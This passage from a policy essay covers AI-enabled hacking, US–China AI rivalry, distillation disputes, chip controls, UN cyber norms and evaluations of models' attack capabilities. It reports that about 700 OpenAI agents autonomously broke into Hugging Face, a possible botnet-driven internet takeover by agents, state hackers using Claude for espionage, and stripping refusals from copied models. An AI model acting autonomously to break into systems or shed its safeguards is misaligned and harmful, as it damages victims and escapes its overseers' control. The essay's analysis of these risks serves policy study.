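The claim about defenders is the most practical part of the case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much a lead could help.

Suppose that the leader's best model can find a certain kind of software flaw today, and that attackers will have a model that can do the same in *L* months. In the meantime, defenders find the flaws and patch them. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the patch every *h* months, the share still exposed when the attackers catch up is

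$$E = 0.5^{L/h}$$

With a lead of six months and *h* = 2, that is 12.5%, rising to 25% if the lead shrinks to four months. These months matter a lot, and an agreement does not itself patch servers. *L* has to be a lead in this particular ability, though. Bauschard points out that a country can be ahead in frontier models but behind in cyber defence, and that a general lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence of what one side can do to the other.

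The formula also implies a tension between Amodei's two aims, because any month of the lead that companies use for caution shortens the defenders' head start. If companies with a six-month lead slow down by four months, they reach the next level of ability only two months before attackers do, and half of the systems are still exposed when attackers reach it. Companies can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by giving defenders a new model well before releasing it to everyone.

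Some systems never get the patch, perhaps because a hospital can't take a machine offline or the manufacturer has closed. If that is true of one system in ten, then

$$E = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{L/h}$$

With *h* = 2, a six-month lead now leaves about 21% exposed and a twelve-month lead about 11%. No lead gets the figure below 10%. Because only the ratio of *L* to *h* matters, halving the time it takes to patch reduces exposure as much as doubling the lead, and it would not antagonize China.

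The model's assumption that attackers have to wait does not hold for flaws that a released AI model can already find. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 open-weight in late July 2026, when it ranked above most of the models Anthropic and OpenAI offered, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). People who downloaded K3 can keep using it whatever American labs build next year. Bessent himself complains that attackers are already using such models. ABC News reports that he also wants American companies to develop more open-source models to counter China's. That might win customers back, but it would give the same attackers another strong model to download.

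Using better models for defence also protects the rival. Companies in China and the United States run a lot of the same software, so when an American model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the patch helps a bank in Shanghai as much as one in Chicago. This is no reason to stop looking for flaws, but much of the benefit is shared, so it is odd to treat it as something a country wins by being ahead.

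A case from July 2026 complicates this argument. About 700 OpenAI agents, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. Roytburg reports that the team turned to an open Chinese model instead. The attack therefore came from a lab in the leading country, and that country's closed models didn't help the victim. This is only one case, and companies could fix the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but a technological lead doesn't guarantee that they will.

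Amodei treats the same incident as a reason to slow down. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet. If he is even roughly right, an American lead creates danger as well as protecting against it.

### The distillation dispute

A technological lead is worth less if the rival can copy the leader's models. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that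 models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

American AI companies block customers in China, so the accused companies allegedly used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that disguise where a request comes from. The accused companies also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and used software that switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

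China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). On the facts, the agencies' account is detailed enough to make a flat denial hard to believe, but it contains at least one careless error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek published later versions of V3, so the agencies may only have got the dates wrong.

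The legal half of the denial is stronger. Distillation is common in the industry, and the agencies call it a legitimate technique. Their main complaint is that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use and got around regional restrictions. Shultz goes a bit too far in regarding the matter as a commercial concern and not a threat to national security. An American company's monitoring and access controls sit on its own servers, so a copied model lacks them, and if the copier publishes the weights, users can strip out the refusals as well. But the abilities the agencies list include legal work, creative writing and customer service, and the closest to hacking is software engineering.

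The dispute is likely to worsen before it improves. The Trump administration has threatened sanctions, and the agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of distillation. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the two governments might discuss the issue in later meetings, once they had built some trust.

### Chip controls and the talks

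Restricting chip exports is the other way to protect a lead. Feith (2026), a former US national security official, told a Senate committee in June that export controls were important to preserving America's advantages in technology, economics and security. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. But Anthropic also concedes that Chinese labs' models are not far behind in intelligence. A big lead in chips has so far produced a much smaller lead in models, which is why supporters of controls care so much about distillation and smuggling.

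On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said a few days later that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence.

Beijing sees the controls as an obstacle to better relations, and loosening them was among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to Roytburg. Other governments share this grievance. At the Security Council that week, Pakistan warned against using safety measures to deny countries technology.

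So far, though, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. The distillation accusation came on 8 September, and by 20 September Bessent had announced that the AI dialogue had begun. The chip restrictions came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the trip that produced the agreement on military decisions. This supports Bessent's practice of competing and negotiating at the same time. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues for much the same combination, on the grounds that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety with China without trusting it, sharing frontier models or slowing down.

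However, neither the dialogue nor the military agreement required either side to give up much. Chip controls will probably matter more if the talks ever turn to major concessions. If Washington asked Beijing to hold back a strong open-weight model for safety reasons, Chinese officials would ask why they should believe those reasons when the US government was openly trying to keep China behind.

### China's case for self-reliance

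Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that discussions of safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Thorbecke reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). In an article by People's Daily Online (2026), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that some Americans describe China's AI industry as a national security threat because they have trouble winning support for blocking ordinary commerce and science.

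Amodei's essay fits this argument well. He expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, a Passage that Global Times quoted. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", although Stan notes that it was one executive's blog post, not White House policy. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. McGuire's position could resolve the contradiction, since pressure can help secure an agreement. But that works only if China gives up hope of catching up, and nothing in its recent behaviour suggests that it will.

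Xiao Qian suspects a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models. She may well be right that Anthropic would profit from tighter restrictions, but it would profit whether or not a Chinese lead was dangerous, so the motive doesn't settle the argument.

The case for self-reliance holds whatever anyone's motives are. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China, and Washington can quickly tighten the supply of chips. A Chinese bank that wants the best available model to defend its network therefore can't count on an American one. China also says it is a victim of American state hacking. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. Beijing's reasoning looks much like Bessent's, that a hostile state is attacking and only one's own technology is dependable.

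Bessent reported that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting worse chips now to depend less on Washington later. This policy still allows some contact. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University told People's Daily Online that the two countries could begin with cooperation in non-sensitive areas.

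The lead-first view has a real weakness as a way of keeping the peace, because only one country can be ahead, whereas both can become more self-reliant. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, will use it to win the whole contest. If Chinese leaders believe that too, they have strong reason to refuse second place. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research firm FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI work, if it thought American companies were close to building it. The scenario is speculative, but a lead big enough to make Americans feel safe could well frighten China.

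In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts more of the lead-first view than most people who want a pact do. She writes that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She proposes that the two governments agree on shared warning signs and on enforceable brakes that apply when those signs appear. Someone would have to verify that both sides apply the brakes. Amodei's embedded evaluators might do this inside American companies, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting American evaluators into DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese ones into OpenAI.

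## The case for rules covering every state, and the UN cyber norms

Even a verifiable agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out the other 191 members of the United Nations. People who want universal rules see this as a practical problem, because attacks cross borders and criminals can move to a country that hasn't agreed to any rules. They also think it is unfair for two powers to set terms for everyone else. A government that had no say in a rule also has less reason to enforce it on its own territory.

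### What a missing country costs

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described how some shared benefits depend on the best effort anyone makes and others on the worst. Finding a flaw in widely used software is a "best-shot" good, since one team can find it and everyone can then install the patch. A sea wall is a "weakest-link" good, because one neglected stretch can let the sea flood the whole island. Keeping strong AI models away from criminals is closer to a weakest-link good, because a criminal needs only one supplier.

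Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group would succeed in 60% of its attacks with the best American model, 55% with the best Chinese one and 25% with the best model from anywhere else. The group uses the best model it can still get, so its success rate is

$$S = \max_{i \notin A} s_i$$

Here *A* is the set of countries that keep their models out of criminals' hands, and *s* is the success rate with each country's best model. If the United States acts alone, the rate falls only from 60% to 55%. If China joins, it falls to 25%. So for now, two countries can achieve most of the possible reduction. But once the success rate with a third country's model reaches 50%, the same two-country deal lowers the overall rate by only 10 points, which illustrates Zheng Lefeng's objection to a purely bilateral arrangement.

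Attackers are harder to control than models. A ransomware gang needs somewhere to live, servers to rent and a way to turn its ransom into cash, and it can find all of these in countries that have never built a frontier model. This is probably the better argument for universal rules, because it holds even if the two leaders stay far ahead in AI.

### The UN, China and Britain

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September 2026 that neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. He also warned that voluntary pauses in development would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In July he had said that "all of humanity" should shape AI, not a handful of powers, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports.

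The UN's main forum for this is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time that month in Geneva. A panel of 40 independent experts presented an assessment of AI's opportunities and risks that took three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). One of them, Song Haitao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards, according to Wang and Chen's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). That is a serious difficulty for universal rules, because a government can sign a promise to test models for hacking ability without employing anyone who knows how. The Dialogue makes no rules, and will next meet in New York in May 2027.

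China's government is the most powerful supporter of rules covering every state, at least in public. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" with an important role for the UN, and for laws and early-warning systems to prevent malicious use. He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, now existed in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years.

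There are reasons to discount some of this. Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", presumably with American chip controls in mind, and encouraged open source, which suits Chinese companies and makes misuse harder to prevent. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), issued at the same event, begins with innovation, AI in industry and open source, and calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power". For many of the governments there, fair AI governance means getting a share of the technology, and stopping criminals is a lower priority. Xi also wants to work with Washington directly, not only through universal rules. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he asked for closer coordination between the two countries on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.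 relations* (2026).

Britain has the most specific plan. It will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should stay "out of the hands of bad actors". Only the last aim is directly about misuse, but prompt reporting and outside checks would also help prevent it. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which partly answers Song's point about capacity.

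The compact would not cover every state. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so a gang could still find many places to operate outside it. The G20's advantage is that the United States, China and Russia all belong, and other governments might adopt a standard that those three had accepted. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker". China may find that hard to accept from one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. Under Burnham's predecessor, Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on AI that China signed at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Britain is also asking others to agree on safeguards before it has passed a dedicated AI law of its own, as *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*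 (Business Quarter, 2026) describes.

### The American refusal

Trump rejected the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, a few hours before he met Xi. He said AI was "almost completely good", though its bad elements needed careful management. Reports differ over what he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) has "global" instead of "robust", and the Turkish news agency Anadolu had "globalist", according to EconoTimes' *Trump Opposes ‘Globalist Regulation’ of AI at APEC Summit in China* (2026). "Robust" would also cover strict domestic rules, but with any of the three wordings he would oppose a treaty with real obligations.

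This reflected existing US policy. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Two days before Trump spoke, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI. He gave no details, as Stan (2026) noted in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*. When a consensus is announced without details, it usually means that no member had to make concessions.

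The refusal looks different to countries such as Singapore and Indonesia. Business Standard reports that the new American chip restrictions require licences for advanced AI chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, all but the last of which belong to APEC. These countries are already subject to AI rules that another country wrote, and a global process would at least give them a vote.

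American opposition matters most in forums that decide by consensus, as most of these do. But the Trump administration doesn't block everything. In July 2025 it let the UN set up a permanent body on cyber security, the latest result of a process that began in 1998.

### From one resolution to eleven norms

In 1998, Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, but it did little more than invite governments to submit their views. Russia wanted an eventual treaty to restrict "information weapons". American officials suspected that Russia was trying to constrain the United States, which was well ahead in computing, and to give governments an excuse to control what people read online. Much of the debate since then has repeated this disagreement.

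The UN assigned the subject to groups of governmental experts, committees of 15 to 25 countries that could report only if every member agreed. The group of 2004–05 produced no report, and the next one issued a short report in 2010. In 2013, a group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed that international law, especially the UN Charter, applies to what states do in cyberspace. China had been reluctant to say so, and without this agreement any government could have argued that international law did not cover hacking at all.

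In 2015, a group of 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Eight cover what states should do, such as helping each other prosecute criminals, and three cover what they should not do, such as damaging another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December, the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

The next group failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to spell out how international law applied, including the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba objected publicly that this would legitimize war in cyberspace, and Russia and China reportedly shared at least part of the objection. Both positions had merit, because soldiers need to know which laws limit them, but listing the conditions for striking back implies that governments may do so.

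The process then split in 2018, when Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member and the United States proposed another expert group of 25. Many countries voted for both proposals, and the General Assembly created both groups. The two groups could easily have produced two sets of rules, but in March 2021 the working group endorsed the existing norms in the first report on the subject negotiated by the UN's whole membership. In May the expert group published more detailed guidance on how to apply the norms.

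A second open working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, ran from 2021 to 2025 and kept agreeing on reports after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its most practical achievement was a contact directory, opened in May 2024, in which each government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to reach during a cyber incident. More than a hundred states have named someone, and the UN secretariat regularly checks that the contacts answer. The group's final report, in July 2025, left the eleven norms unchanged and created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Members could not agree on a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, so they left that to the new body.

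### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes the Global Mechanism as a permanent, open and inclusive forum for state-led discussions. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador.

Delegates spent much of the July meeting on procedure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* ("ICTs" are information and communication technologies). López had appointed Australia and Egypt to lead a group on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead one on building countries' basic capacities. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that member states should formally choose such leaders. Some governments had also objected to outside organisations taking part, including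 the London think tank Chatham House. Other governments complained that this shut out expertise, which seems fair, as private companies own most of the networks under discussion and build nearly all of the AI models.

Delegations agreed more about threats. Several called ransomware the most acute and costly danger, and France, Japan and Brazil were among those that described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. Russia, however, still holds to its old priorities. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) ("The Global Mechanism in action"), published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives an official view that the greatest danger is the use of information technology to undermine states' sovereignty and interfere in their internal affairs. That description could cover a website that criticizes the government as well as the hacking of a ministry.

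Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on AI. AI-enabled cyber misuse could then go unaddressed, because the Mechanism may leave safeguards on models to the Global Dialogue, while the Dialogue, whose mandate excludes military matters, may leave hacking to the Mechanism. The group on new threats is the natural place to deal with both safeguards and hacking. In mid-November López circulated questions to guide the group's discussions, so it should become clear fairly soon whether it will take this on.

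### The norms applied to a criminal group

A ransomware gang might live in one country, use an AI model hosted in a second, and lock hospital computers in a third. Apart from the AI, this would be much like the 2021 attack that crippled Ireland's health service, which came up at the July meeting. The eleven UN norms are addressed to governments, so the gang cannot break them, but they help establish what the third country can reasonably ask of the other two.

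The norm on critical infrastructure is narrow. A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages such infrastructure, or impairs its use, contrary to the state's obligations under international law. The gang's home country has broken this norm if one of its intelligence officers picked the hospitals, but not if its police merely ignored the attacks. A companion norm is more useful here, because it holds that states should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity from their territory aimed at another state's critical infrastructure. The victim state can therefore ask the host country to get the gang cut off from the model.

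Under another norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts". Lawyers normally reserve that phrase for breaches by states, so a government unwilling to act could argue that an ordinary crime doesn't count. The 2021 expert group made this harder to argue by saying that states should not permit non-state actors to use their territory for such acts. It also explained that "knowingly" does not require a government to monitor everything on its networks, but once the government learns of an attack, or another state notifies it of one in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to deal with the attack.

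What is feasible depends on how the gang runs the model:

| How the gang runs the model | What the host country can do once warned | What the gang can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Through an account with an AI company | Have the company close the account and keep its records | Open another account, or switch companies |
| As an open-weight model on a rented server | Have the server's owner shut it down and preserve the data | Load the same file onto a server elsewhere |
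| As an open-weight model on its own machines | Nothing, since no foreign host is involved | Carry on until its home country acts |

In the last case, the country whose company trained and released the model has no duty under the territory norm, because the attack doesn't come from its territory. The closest thing to a duty is another norm, under which states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. But a model that also writes legal letters and fixes spreadsheets isn't obviously a malicious tool, and China would surely resist a reading that covered its open-weight models.

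The norm on vulnerabilities applies if the gang's model found a new flaw in the hospitals' software. Under it, states should encourage people to report flaws responsibly and should share information about remedies. If the AI company sees the flaw in its records, it should tell the software's maker, who can write a patch for everyone. The host country's intelligence service might prefer to keep the flaw for its own use, and the norm is too weak to prevent this because states need only "encourage" reporting.

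National practice can drift far from this norm, as China's has. Since September 2021, software makers there have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later traced how the ministry shares them with bodies tied to Chinese intelligence. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program, and privately told the American foundation that maintains it, as the norm is meant to encourage. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told it too. The United States also keeps some flaws secret, after an internal review that weighs their intelligence value against the risk to the public.

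A last norm protects computer emergency response teams, the specialists who handle serious incidents for a country. States should not harm another state's teams or use their own to carry out attacks. In the example, the victim's team would ask its counterpart in the host country for records from the server, and each has to believe that the other is not a front for hackers. Public accusations that a state has broken this norm are rare, perhaps because states give up little by following it. But trust between the teams has still declined. Their international association suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, and China's national virus emergency centre blamed Volt Typhoon on the Americans.

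Everything above begins with a message from the victim, so the contact directory may matter more than it sounds. Without it, a small country's officials might spend a day finding the right person in a foreign ministry. The US–China incident channel would do a similar job for two governments that already know how to reach each other, though neither arrangement requires the person who answers to act.

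### A treaty against cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, unlike the norms, is binding and targets criminals directly. It began as a Russian proposal in 2019. Russia had never joined the existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, and objected to a provision that allows investigators to reach some data in another country without its government's permission. The General Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024. At a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, it gained 72 signatories, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union, but not the United States. The convention takes effect only after 40 ratifications.

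The convention has several provisions that would help in the hospital case. Members must make it a crime to break into computers or interfere with them, keep a contact available around the clock, and help each other preserve and obtain electronic evidence. If a country refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen, as Russia does, it should refer the case to its own prosecutors. The convention also covers tools, but only if they were designed or adapted primarily for crime. That would probably include a model retrained to write ransomware and sold on a criminal forum, but it wouldn't include the original general-purpose model.

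Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several large technology companies opposed the convention. Their main complaint is that its powers to collect and share evidence extend to any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no hacking was involved. Some governments punish criticism or homosexuality that severely. Supporters reply that a country can refuse a request it believes is meant to persecute someone on grounds such as political opinion, religion or sex. This protects people only if the country holding the evidence is willing to refuse, so it doesn't help when that country agrees with the persecution.

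Security researchers also worry that prosecutors could treat well-meant testing of other people's systems as illegal access, since the convention doesn't require countries to exempt it. If the treaty deterred researchers who find flaws before criminals do, it would undermine its own purpose.

### Do states keep the norms?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often states follow or break the UN cyber norms. Most breaches are secret, attribution is slow, and when a state quietly follows a norm, there is nothing to observe. UNIDIR surveys how governments carry out the UN's recommendations, but the survey relies on what they choose to report about themselves.

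Compliance with the norms started badly. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the expert group's report, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack, and Russia had been a member of the group that wrote the norm on critical infrastructure. Volt Typhoon is harder to judge against that norm, because its hackers entered American infrastructure but have not damaged it. If China ever admitted responsibility, it could argue that it had kept to the letter of the norm.

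Most states do not attack each other's power stations, but this restraint began before the UN cyber norms existed, so it would be wrong to credit the norms with it. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the incidents were minor. Fear of retaliation or a lack of skill may explain the restraint both before and after the norms.

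Research on what governments say after an attack is also discouraging. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined eleven cyber operations and found that the states involved mostly preferred silence and ambiguity to invoking international law. They studied law, not the UN's voluntary norms, but a government that won't say a state has broken a binding rule is unlikely to say much about breaches of a voluntary one.

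The best-known defence of non-binding norms is *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), by the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the international lawyer Duncan Hollis. It argues that people pay too much attention to the text of a norm and too little to the process around it. A norm grows stronger as states reward each other for following it, persuade each other that it is right, or copy the states they want to resemble. Agreeing on a list of norms is therefore an early step, and a norm can survive a breach, because other states' responses also shape what everyone expects next time. A later article by Finnemore and Hollis argues that naming a state and the rule it broke can help to establish the rule.

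There is some evidence for this. When the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022 for hacking a satellite network an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, it called the attack contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Such language was much less common in the years that Efrony and Shany studied. Russia also denies such attacks and doesn't claim a right to carry them out, but this is weak evidence that it respects the norm. A denial has no downside and makes retaliation less likely, so a government that cared nothing for norms would also deny its attacks.

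The penalties for breaking the norms have been too small to change the behaviour of a state that really wanted to attack, though critics slightly overstate the case when they say there have been none. The European Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in 2020, and the United States has indicted Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean officers. Hardly any of the accused have appeared in court, however, and the operations continued.

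Even when states comply with a rule, it might not have changed their behavior much. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than they would have done anyway. Rules that all 193 UN members can accept are especially likely to require this little. The norm on emergency response teams, which states seem to keep, looks like an example. The norm on critical infrastructure, however, requires armed forces to give up something they value, and some of them have refused.

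The norms on criminals fall somewhere in between. Following them mostly takes police time and a little loss of pride, so they should be easier for a government to keep than limits on its own hackers. But a gang that robs only foreigners does its home country no harm, and may bring in money or do the occasional favour for the intelligence services. At the July meeting, European governments and others complained that the line between state operations and criminal groups was blurring. A government that benefits from such a gang is unlikely to answer a request from a foreign hospital's emergency team, even if it agreed to the norms in New York.

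## Does AI-enabled hacking threaten both sides?

Narrow cooperation makes the most sense if AI-enabled cyber misuse hurts both countries. If nearly all the victims were American, Chinese officials could treat cooperation as a favour to Washington and ask for something in return, such as looser chip controls. Similarly, in the worked example on sharing warnings, a quite hostile state refused to take part once each warning was worth about a fifth more to its rival. So it matters who has been attacked, by whom, and how much of the work AI did.

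### What the best models can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected technology and security companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which is harder than finding them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic measured scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws.

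AISI's tests are better evidence than a company's claims about its new product, because the company has an interest in describing it as powerful. In the simpler tests, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

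AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on The Last Ones, one of its simulated company networks. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. A later version, also called Mythos Preview, doubled the number of successes, so a published score can go out of date before the next product launch.

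The shorter tests are now too easy to show much. In AISI's May results, the newest models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that set, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. AISI's estimates for long tasks were already unreliable because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

The most striking result came in December, on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI had built with stronger security controls and no deliberately open route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve runs are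 not many, but if the model's true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The second limitation is probably more serious, because defenders of a real network may stop a model that sets off many alarms well before five hours have passed. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use the model this way. Still, the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That seems sensible, since many real networks have nobody monitoring them at night.

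### How long an attacker has to wait

Since most criminals can't get an unrestricted copy of the best closed models, the strongest model they can use freely is the best open-weight one. The gap between the two therefore matters more to most victims than how capable the best closed models are.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which a model receives a known flaw and has to build a working exploit for it. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

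That sounds like a comfortable margin, but in time it is fairly short. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then a lag of *g* months means that the frontier model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{g/4.7}$$

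If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, the best closed model can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an open one can. So when the best closed model can do ten hours of expert work, an open one might manage about 3.5 to 5.5 hours. This estimate is rough because recent progress has come in jumps, and AISI warned that open models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Neither model solved AISI's hardest range. Moonshot had published its model's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Moonshot's model refused none of AISI's tasks, although the company had filtered cyberattack material from its training data, and each successful attack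 cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

An attacker who downloads such a model can use it against a hospital in Ohio or one in Hunan. The capability evidence therefore suggests that both countries are exposed, but it is harder to establish whether both are being hurt.

### State hackers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

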